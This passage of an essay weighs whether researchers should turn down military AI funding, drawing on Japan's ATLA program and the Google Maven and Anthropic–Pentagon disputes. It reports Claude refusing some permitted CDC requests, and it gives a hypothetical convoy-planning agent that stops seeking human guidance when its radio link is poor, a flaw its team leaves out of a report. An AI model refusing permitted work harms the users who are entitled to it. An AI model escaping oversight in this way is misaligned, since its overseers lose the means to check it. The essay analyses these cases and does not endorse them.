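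The biggest concession was the subsidy track, which ATLA added in 2025. Until then it had commissioned all the research under contract, and as late as 2023 it stressed that the money was "not a subsidy". ATLA owns the equipment that a team buys under a contract and normally takes it back at the end, whereas equipment bought with a subsidy goes to the researcher's institution. Patents belong to the researchers, although they may have to license them to the government or to someone it names. Private companies can't use this track, so it is plainly meant for universities and public institutes. In the same year, ATLA offered multi-year contracts more widely. Small projects had previously needed a new contract every year, which is awkward for a professor who has to employ someone for three years.

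ATLA had a motive to make such changes. In its 2023 document, it listed revising the call and publicizing the program among its efforts to attract good proposals. An agency with plenty of excellent applicants has less need to do this, so the universities may have gained some bargaining power by staying away.

But the timing makes it hard to credit the refusals with much. The subsidy track arrived eight years after the council's statement, and university applications had already doubled in 2023 and nearly doubled again in 2024 under the old contracts. The new track may have sped up a return that was already happening. According to the ministry's *Overview of the Security Technology Research Promotion Program*, 29 of the 49 awards in 2025 were subsidies, and universities won two and a half times as many awards as the year before. In 2026, only 14 of 47 awards were subsidies, yet universities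 did better still. These counts don't clearly show which track researchers preferred, because they can submit the same project to both and ATLA decides which one to use.

Other changes brought the program closer to the military. Since 2020 the ministry has had a "bridging research" scheme that develops promising results toward use in defense equipment, according to its 2022 review sheet. Japan's Finance Ministry reports that, starting with the 2025 awards, ATLA has analyzed a theme's possible defense uses before adopting it and shared the analysis with the committee that selects projects. ATLA also planned more workshops where researchers discuss their results with the armed forces and companies. Usefulness for defense equipment is still not a criterion for choosing projects, according to ATLA's 2026 guide. But the committee now knows what the ministry hopes to do with the results, and researchers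 who accept the freer terms of 2026 join a program with a shorter path to military use.

### Why the universities came back

Money is the most common explanation. The government turned the national universities into separate corporations in 2004 and has since cut their grants. In *Coercing and Enticing Universities to Research Military Technology*, Diao (2026) puts the cut at more than 10%. Diao writes for a Chinese state news agency and is critical of the Japanese government, but cites an estimate by Japan's *Asahi Shimbun* that a weaker yen and more expensive materials had at least halved the real value of universities' state funding in ten years. Tetsuhiko Nakajima, a professor emeritus at Nagoya University, told the newspaper that defense money is very attractive to researchers in this situation.

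But a lack of money alone can't explain why the universities returned when they did. Their grants were already shrinking in 2019 and 2020, when they sent only nine applications a year. Something else probably changed too, making it easier to apply for money they had needed for years, although they may just have held out until their savings and patience ran low.

The Science Council may have contributed to the change. Misato Matsuoka, an associate professor at Teikyo University, thinks its position on dual-use technology has been more balanced since 2022, according to the *South China Morning Post*, as cited in Mulko's *Japan's Universities Have Cast Off the Taboo on Military Research* (2026). In July 2022 the council's president wrote to a government minister that it wasn't realistic to sort research by its potential military use. The council didn't withdraw its 2017 statement, but a university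 that wanted to apply could now find some support in the letter. University applications rose from 11 to 23 in the next call. The letter may have had little to do with the rise, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had also made many people in Japan more worried about defense. *Japanese universities 'cautiously commit' to defence research* (Times Higher Education, 2026) attributes the change to financial pressure and geopolitical instability.

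The government also put pressure on the council. The Shinano Mainichi Shimbun argues that the council's 2017 statement provoked this pressure, which ended with the government turning the council from a state body into a corporation. If so, the council's public objection led the government to weaken it. The newspaper also argues that universities then felt freer to apply. The council became a corporation only in October 2026, after that year's call had closed, but parliament had passed the law the year before, so universities could already expect the change.

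Individual universities then changed their rules. Shinshu University had barred applications because the results might be used for military purposes. It lifted the ban in November 2025 and won three awards the following year, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at normal pressure. The university says it reviewed the applications strictly, but the Shinano Mainichi Shimbun complains that its procedure is unclear and that its leaders ignored objections from staff and students. Hokkaido University, which had withdrawn in 2018, won a large award in 2024 for research on diamond electronics.

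Once some universities had changed their minds, others probably found it easier to follow. The 30 university awards of 2026 went to 19 universities, according to *Stop the Military Mobilization That Deceives Researchers* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, Akahata. Eleven universities won for the first time, including Nagoya, Osaka and Keio.

Defense minister Shinjiro Koizumi said that academia's attitude to defense had "clearly" changed (J-CAST News, *Koizumi Welcomes Surge in University Applications for Defense Research*, 2026). He is probably right, but the 2026 application figures exaggerate the change. ATLA added medicine as a theme that year, including trauma care, infectious disease and treatment for post-traumatic stress. Medical projects won 11 of the 47 awards, more than any other theme. Some of the new applicants may have had no objection to defense money before,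 but nothing to propose that fit the themes.

### What the return did to everyone else

The universities' return is also a test of replaceability, in the opposite direction. The number of awards fell slightly, from 49 in 2025 to 47 in 2026. Universities won ten more, companies won two more, and public institutes won fourteen fewer. Since the total didn't grow, the extra university projects took places that other teams would otherwise have had.

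The year before, in 2025, the number of awards nearly doubled by contrast, while the budget grew by only about 10%, so universities and public institutes could both gain. When an agency has unusually many applicants, it can sometimes fund more of them by making smaller awards or leaving more of the cost to later budgets.

The effect of refusing has also changed since 2022. Back then, a team from a company or a public institute would most likely have replaced a university researcher who refused. In 2026 ATLA turned down 261 university applications, so the replacement could easily be another professor with similar training and perhaps similar scruples. ATLA funded only about 10% of university applications, so the expected effect of not applying was about a tenth of $\Delta$.

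Akahata's *Universities to Be Commissioned for Weapons Development Research* (2026) reported in November that the ministry wants to start commissioning universities to do research for weapons development in fiscal 2027 or later. The government had already decided in July to build up defense-related research at universities and to set up secure research bases outside their campuses by fiscal 2030, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Work with Industries, Academia on Dual-Use Tech*. Universities that came back for basic research with no limits on publishing may soon have to decide whether to accept money on quite different terms.

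## Is the replacement team likely to be less careful?

ATLA's figures show which teams replaced the universities in Japan, but not whether those teams were less careful. Premise 3, that the replacement team will be less careful, has the least direct evidence of the four. People also use "careful" to mean different things, and evidence about one meaning may be useless for another.

### Three meanings of "less careful"

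Suppose DARPA pays for an AI agent that plans supply convoys, and wants it to stop and ask for human guidance when the stakes are high. A less careful team might do *weaker research*. It might test the agent in twenty easy situations, see the agent ask for help every time, and conclude that it is safe. A better team would test hundreds of situations, including some designed to fool the agent.

A team might also *disclose less*. For example, it might test thoroughly and find that the agent stops asking for help when the radio link is poor, but leave this out of its report because it wants money for the next phase.

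A team might instead accept *fewer limits on use*. It might test the agent well and report the radio problem, but then hand everything over without asking what else the department might do with it. Another team might have insisted that nobody adapt the agent to choose targets.

These faults needn't go together. An experienced defense contractor might test better than any university and report every flaw to the program manager, yet ask for no limits. A professor with strong views on autonomous weapons might be a sloppy experimenter. Who is judging also matters, because someone who shares Rorvig's fear of reliable military AI may prefer the sloppier team.

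Disclosure depends partly on where a team works. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, according to Widder and colleagues. By default, its researchers must be free to publish the work this money funds, though the university allows restricted work in some semi-independent units and, by exception, in ordinary departments. If one Carnegie Mellon professor declines a grant and a colleague in the same department takes it, the same publication policy applies. A company that took the grant might report every flaw to DARPA but publish nothing.

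Few research teams can limit how their work is used. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* recounts how the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could refuse because it controls access to its models. A university team that publishes its methods can't control who uses them. In much basic research, therefore, neither a careful team nor a careless one would limit how the work is used.

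### Who is left when careful teams refuse

There is still a simple reason to expect a less careful replacement. Suppose five teams could do a project, with scores for care of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the agency picks one at random, the average score is 5. If the two most careful teams refuse, the agency picks from the other three and the average falls to 3, even though no team has become less careful.

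The drop in score is larger when the team that declines has already won. If a team that scores 9 wins the grant and declines it, a random replacement will score 4 on average, a drop of 5. But if the next team on the list scores 7, the drop is only 2.

All this depends on *which* teams refuse. If the teams with scores of 9 and 1 refuse, the other three still average 5. If the two least careful teams stay away because they hate paperwork, the average rises to 7. In general, the average care of the willing teams is

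$$\bar{c} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c, w)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $c$ is a team's care score, $w$ is 1 if the team is willing and 0 if it isn't, and the bars mean averages over all five teams. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(c, w)$, is negative if careful teams tend to be unwilling. In the original example it is $-1.2$ and the willing share is 0.6, so the average is $5 - 2 = 3$. If care and willingness are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and refusals don't lower the average however many there are.

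Some people leave military work because they care how others will use it. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's existing military contracts, not over speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. Departures like hers could leave behind a staff that asks for fewer limits on use, but they are not evidence that the remaining engineers test their models less thoroughly.

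### The unilateralist's curse

A similar problem arises when any one of several people can do something without the others' agreement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes imaginary scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The scientist most willing to disclose it has therefore decided for the whole group.

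In their model, an act has a true value $V$, and each of $N$ people estimates it with a random error. They all want what is best, and each acts if their own estimate is above zero. If $V$ is negative, the chance that at least one of them acts is

$$1 - F(-V)^N$$

where $F(-V)$ is the chance that one person's error is too small to make the act look good. Suppose $V$ is $-1$ and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would go ahead about 16% of the time, but at least one of five would go ahead about 58% of the time.

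If five teams consider a harmful defense-funded project and four turn it down, the fifth is probably the one that overestimated its value the most. A team that is too optimistic about a project may also be slow to notice when it goes wrong.

But Bostrom and colleagues assumed that the act has the same value whoever does it, which contradicts premise 3. The curse can explain why a bad project goes ahead, but not why the team that does it would be careless. They also assumed that everyone is altruistic and errs independently, but real teams need money, disagree about war, and talk to each other. And in the HIV case nobody chooses who acts, whereas an agency with three willing teams can pick the most careful one. The most willing team determines whether the project goes ahead only if all the others refuse.

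Bostrom and colleagues also covered the reverse case, in which any one person can *spoil* a plan that needs everybody. A researcher with a rare skill could be in this position. If a good project cannot go ahead without that researcher, one overly pessimistic judgment is enough to stop it.

As a remedy, they suggest that a rational person ask what the act would be worth *if* their own decision turned out to be the one that mattered. In one version of the model, each of four people should act only if their estimate is at least 1, not just above zero. This complicates the earlier result that a low replacement probability favors accepting a useful project. If $p$ is low because every other qualified team thought the project harmful, the researcher should probably lower their own estimate of its value, $A$. If the others declined because of the paperwork, their refusals are not evidence against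 the project.

Colleagues' disapproval isn't decisive, though. Bostrom and his coauthors conceded that unilateral acts may have done more good than harm historically. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgment of most people with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up their concession as an objection.

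### How easily can other teams step in?

An agency has to go further down its list when fewer people can do the work. Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that the number of such people is hard to increase. Most research money pays salaries, and the supply of scientists responds weakly to pay. When the US government spends more on research, a significant part of the increase therefore goes to higher wages for existing scientists.

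Goolsbee found in US wage data that government research spending raised scientists' pay, especially in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, got no such raise, according to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30 to 50% too high, and that the spending crowds out private research by making scientists more expensive.

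If he is right, the agency usually takes a replacement team away from other work, so the value of that work, $T_R$, may matter as much as how careful the team is.

Later evidence points the other way. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10% increase in publicly funded defense research led to 4.3% more private research, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank (ITIF 2019). They used data from many rich countries and from French firms. In their abstract, which appears in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, they attribute the increase to more research jobs and not just higher labor costs. Companies can evidently find more researchers when they have reason to, though that doesn't mean a program manager can find a second team for a specialized project within a few months.

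Getting existing scientists to change topic is also expensive. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes issues a call for applications, with money set aside, on a topic it wants more people to study. Myers measured how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the money on offer and on how similar their earlier publications were to the call.

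Similarity mattered far more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had an effect roughly 100 times larger than being at the 80th percentile. In an earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

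In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers gives some reasons why switching research topics is hard. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and scientists have specialized knowledge and preferences about what they study. AI researchers usually need less specialized equipment, so switching may be easier for them, but someone who has spent ten years on computer vision would still have a lot to learn about controlling AI agents.

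New people don't quickly fill the gap either. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that PhD applicants who try to change discipline face a penalty in admissions. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seems to remove about three quarters of that penalty. Those who enroll are less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to do exceptional work.

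The most likely replacement is therefore a team that already works on something very similar. In a small field such as AI control, many of those teams chose the topic because they worry about unsafe AI, so after a single refusal the money might well go to another safety-minded researcher. If all of them refuse, the manager has to pay outsiders to switch, accept people with less relevant experience, or fund something else. The outsiders may still be good scientists. Myers estimated that the NIH's targeted calls attracted scientists who were more productive, perhaps enough to make up for the extra cost.

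### How different is the runner-up?

An agency that ranks proposals well might still get a much weaker project when it funds a proposal further down its list. Most of the evidence on this also comes from the NIH, and it suggests reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but struggle to rank those near the funding cutoff.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 NIH grants. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse led to 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations, even after accounting for the scientists' past records. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the grants that had scored in the top fifth, where funding decisions are usually close, and found that scores within that group predicted productivity poorly.

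Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications, all of which had eventually won funding. The reviewers didn't agree about which were better. They might have agreed more if some of the applications had been bad.

If a program has money for four projects and one of the four teams declines, the agency can fund the fifth-ranked proposal, which may be about as good as the fourth. The drop in quality is larger if the outstanding team declines, because the agency still replaces it with the fifth-ranked proposal.

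None of these studies measured care, and publications and citations are poor measures of it. A team can publish a lot while leaving out its failures. If reviewers don't score how candidly a team reports its mistakes or what limits it would ask for, the agency's choice is roughly random with respect to these qualities, as in the example.

### Who is willing to take the money?

The best available survey of willingness to do defense-funded AI work is *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Aiken, Kagan and Page emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at US companies between March and May 2020, and 160 answered. Of the 140 who gave their general view of working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, 38% were positive, nearly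 40% neutral, and less than a quarter negative.

Their answers depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues randomly gave each person one of several imaginary contracts and asked whether they would work on it. Of those asked about predicting extreme weather to help US disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% of those asked about augmented reality headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle. These groups had only 21 and 19 people, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield projects was statistically significant.

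We can use these figures to estimate how bad the selection effect could get. Suppose care is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the least careful people are always the first to accept. If a share $w$ of people is willing, the average care among them is $5w$, which is 4.3 for the disaster project and 2.1 for the headsets. If care is unrelated to willingness, the average is 5 for both. The truth is probably in between, and a less careful replacement is a much bigger danger for a battlefield project like the headsets than for disaster relief.

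Aiken and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing. The most common answer was a global benefit such as humanitarian relief, and a majority chose funding for basic research only. Just over 40% chose defensive applications, a stronger department commitment to safety and security, or a stronger commitment on privacy and bias. The department had adopted ethical principles for AI that February, but 67% of those asked hadn't heard of them, and more than half said the principles made no difference to their willingness.

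People with a negative view of defense work overwhelmingly cited discomfort with how the department would use it. People with a positive view were more concerned about security clearances and underfunded projects, and only a minority shared that discomfort. This is fairly direct evidence that people willing to do defense work care less about limits on use. But nearly everybody who answered the question said they regularly think about the potential consequences of their technology, and that must include most of the people willing to do defense work.

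People who had worked for an employer with defense contracts were more positive too. In a commentary on the survey, Gupta (2020) suggested that they may have found the work worthwhile, or that repeated exposure may have made it seem normal. If exposure has this effect, a careful team that accepts the money could gradually become more like the team it wanted to keep out. The researcher would then have to lower $A$, bringing it closer to $R$, the project's value if the replacement team does it.

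The response rate was 4%, so the people who answered may have had unusual views. They also worked in industry, while most applicants for a program like AI Forge work at universities. They answered six years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which may have changed many minds in either direction.

There seems to be no comparable survey of AI researchers from 2025 or 2026, though recent polls have surveyed other groups. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 67% of 1,976 US adults said technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used even if the government disagrees.

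A survey of national security practitioners is more relevant to whether people who work with the military worry about safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) conducted it between April 30 and July 15, 2026, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...*). IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that a third of all respondents expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. Working for the military doesn't stop people from taking these dangers seriously, although they may find it harder to delay a project because of a danger than to worry about it.

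### Is refusing a sign of care?

Defenders of the willing teams can reply that refusing defense money has little to do with how well a team tests an AI agent. A pacifist may refuse every defense grant and still run careless experiments. Others refuse because they want to publish freely or avoid the reporting requirements. A team that accepts may test more carefully because its members have friends in the army who will depend on the system.

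The reply that the next team would be about as careful is strong if "careful" means doing good research. The NIH evidence doesn't suggest that the next team would do much worse research, unless the team that refuses is exceptional or the whole field stays away. The reply is weaker if "careful" means limiting how the research is used, since discomfort about use is the main reason people give for refusing. Teams that accept the money are probably less careful about use on average, but a research grant often gives them little chance to act on that difference.

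The evidence on disclosure is the thinnest, so a researcher may have to check whether the likely runners-up report failures in their papers and whether they have released test data that made their own systems look bad. A team that gets most of its income from one agency has more to lose by reporting bad news, but this applies just as much to a safety-minded lab that accepts a large grant and hires six people with it.

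Premise 3 also becomes less plausible as more people accept the argument. If safety-minded researchers widely believe they should take defense money to keep it from careless teams, many of them will apply, and one who declines will probably be replaced by another safety-minded researcher. The premise is most plausible where most careful researchers have decided to stay away, and a researcher considering a grant there should first find out why.

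## What happened when AI companies refused military work?

When a research team turns down a defense grant, outsiders can rarely find out who got the money. Refusals by big AI companies are easier to trace, because reporters, employees and judges follow their contracts. These contracts pay for products, such as access to an AI model, so they are an imperfect guide to research grants. But they show who stepped in after a refusal, how quickly, and sometimes on what terms.

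### Google leaves Project Maven

The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to get AI into military use quickly. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so its first task was building software to pick out objects such as vehicles. Google joined as a subcontractor. Its share was reportedly worth about $9 million, very little for Google, but some executives hoped it would lead to much larger contracts.

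More than 4,000 employees signed a letter accusing Google of being "in the business of war", and in June 2018 the company said it would stop working on Maven, according to MIT Technology Review. Google let its contract run out in March 2019, which gave the Defense Department about nine months to find someone else.

The department had little trouble doing so. Google had never been the only supplier, and Anduril, a new weapons company, started work on Maven before Google's contract ended. Microsoft and Amazon also took on Maven work. By the end of 2019, Palantir, a data analysis software company, had a leading role.

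Maven then expanded beyond its original purpose. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and helps officers choose targets. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million, and a year later the department raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that the system become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the budget.

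Maven's total funding was about $70 million in its first year. Palantir's contract covers only part of the program, and its limit averages roughly $255 million a year, although the department doesn't have to spend all of it.

Google's exit may have helped change Pentagon policy for a while. An advisory board began drafting ethical principles for military AI in 2018, and the department adopted them in February 2020. The protest was probably one reason, though the department also had to reassure allies and its own officers. But in a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", and told staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

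The effect on Google's own rules is clearer. Within days of the announcement, Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for the JEDI cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit these principles. So the military lost Google's help on more than one project.

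Google removed both bans in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them, as the researcher Alex Turner recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI lab, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead.

Maven is strong evidence for premise 1, that the agency will spend the money anyway. It also supports premise 2, that the money goes to the same kind of project, since the program continued and grew. Nobody knows whether it would have grown in the same direction if Google had stayed.

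The evidence on premise 3, that the replacement is less careful, is poor. Brendan McCord, who had worked on Maven, urged dissenting technology workers in 2019 to choose "constructive engagement" over opting out, because he thought this would help the military avoid bad decisions. The companies that replaced Google were more willing to do military work. But the Pentagon rejected Freedom of Information Act requests for documents about Maven, so outsiders couldn't compare how well the suppliers tested their software.

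Premise 4, that refusing has no other important consequences, was false for several years because the episode kept Google out of other weapons work. By 2026, little of that effect remained.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contract terms always banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department didn't treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputed these facts, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

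That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He objected to surveillance because he thought AI made new kinds of it possible that existing law wasn't written to address. If so, a promise to obey the law would offer little protection.

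On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Here the buyer himself stated premise 1. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree, or he would label it a "supply chain risk" or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

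Amodei refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In early March the department issued the formal designation and gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

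The department had a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, argued that even a harmless-sounding term such as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and that elected leaders should make such decisions. The limits also raised a practical worry, because an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a company's response. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December meeting Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits.

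In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) defends Anthropic. He accepts that this worry could justify ending the contract but objects to the additional punishment. Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Microsoft also opposed the designation, yet both later sold the department their own technology.

### Who filled the gap, and on what terms

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of Hegseth's deadline. The department could move that fast because it already had other suppliers. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had all agreed in 2025 to develop military prototypes.

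Google signed a classified agreement in late April. By early May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on May 1 the department named eight companies, including Google, with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

The table compares Anthropic's terms with those of two of the replacements, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published excerpts from its contract and amended those terms in early March. Google didn't publish its contract, so the last column relies on press reports.

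| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses allowed, two banned | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | The AI is not intended for them, and should not be used for them, without appropriate human oversight |
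| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law | Same wording as for autonomous weapons |
| Safety filters | A monitor that records risk scores but cannot intervene | OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems | Google changes its filters at the government's request |

The clauses on autonomous weapons differ most. Anthropic's ban was outright, while OpenAI's applies only where another rule already requires human control. The department's main policy on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment and a review by senior officials, but doesn't prohibit them. A weapon that passed this review could be allowed under OpenAI's contract but not under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so the department can't loosen the limits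 by rewriting its policy.

On surveillance, OpenAI came closer to Anthropic's position. At first it relied mostly on existing law, but after criticism it added language that also covers tracking Americans with personal data bought from companies, which is one of the main legal ways to watch large numbers of people. Lawyers could still dispute the meaning of "intentional" and "consistent with applicable law", and according to Turner, some analysts found wide loopholes in OpenAI's contract.

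OpenAI said its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Anthropic's limits were only written terms, and the company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. OpenAI kept its models in the cloud under its own safety software and planned to involve staff with security clearances. It accepted looser limits but may be better able to notice violations.

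Google's terms look weakest, since saying that a system "should not" be used in some way is closer to advice than to a ban. Fortune quoted Turner complaining that Google had affirmed it couldn't veto uses of its AI. Google said it still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

The order of these deals may help explain the difference. Wiblin says the department accepted conditions for ending the contract from OpenAI that it had called intolerable from Anthropic a month earlier. In the last days of February, the department was about to lose a major supplier, which probably gave OpenAI some bargaining power. Google negotiated two months later, when the department had more alternatives. If that is the reason, Anthropic's refusal improved the terms for the first company to replace it but did little for the next.

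### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

The department had also asked OpenAI for a version of its AI with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely turn down a user's request. Biddle revealed this on September 8, 2026, using documents that The Intercept had obtained through a lawsuit. The phrase appeared in an update to OpenAI's 2025 contract. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of the update that day. The request came almost three weeks before Anthropic's final refusal, so it can't have been a response to it.

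OpenAI said that the phrase was not in the contract it signed. According to its spokesperson, The Intercept appeared to have an early draft, and the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. A department spokesperson said that the phrase isn't in any *current* contract with OpenAI, according to ifeng's *US Defense Department Reportedly Asked OpenAI for a Special Version of Its AI* (2026). OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right, but the public documents don't settle the matter.

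The request wasn't unreasonable in itself. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Military users who work on explosives or computer attacks would run into such refusals often. But a refusal can stop a user who is breaking the contract, and a model that almost never refuses lacks this protection.

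### The court cases

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. The California court ruled in its favor on August 27, 2026. It set aside the designation under the first law and found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it. The department's conduct had made its fears hard to believe. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". The court also said that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

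The D.C. Circuit appeals court decided the case under the second law on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the decision to exclude Claude from the department's supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the reasoning. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the buyer wants, and the majority held that the motive doesn't matter. Anthropic pointed out that it couldn't switch off a model it had already delivered. The judges answered that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

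Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the label for deliberate sabotage, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. A week later, 17 former senior officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling threatened all defense contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The exclusion stands until the court agrees to a rehearing. It hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

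Both laws deal with products in sensitive information systems. A professor who declines a research grant supplies no such products and so has little reason to fear this penalty.

### Turner's attempt to stop Google's deal

Alex Turner worked on AI alignment at Google DeepMind. In January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people, he started a campaign to stop Google from selling services to the agencies involved. When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use", he tried to keep Google from agreeing.

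Turner's plan depended on how hard employees were to replace. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says he expected Google to cope easily with losing 100 ordinary research engineers, but not ten people who were hard to replace. Perhaps Jeff Dean alone would be enough. Dean, the chief scientist, had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition to Dean within a day or two. Dean then signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which went against the company line.

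Turner wanted Dean to threaten to leave if Google signed. He doesn't know whether Dean did but guesses not, because he would have expected such a threat to produce at least some binding limits. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner.

Turner also looked for help outside Google. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who has campaigned against autonomous weapons for years, agreed at a conference in February to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The association promised its members a vote. Turner says the vote never took place and no statement was issued, and that one reason he heard was a lack of time before Anthropic's deadline.

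Senior managers had insisted that Google wouldn't sign. It signed hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked its chief executive to refuse, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner found out from a group chat at 11:45 that night, and he left on June 9 without another job.

Other employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues. Turner praised Dean for honoring his pledge but acknowledged that no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon.

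This is Turner's side of the story, and he warns that readers can't check how he describes other people. His belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is also untested. Even if Dean had, the department would still have had OpenAI. Turner's best chance was in late February, when a refusal by Google would have added to Anthropic's and left the department with fewer good alternatives.

### The premises in 2026

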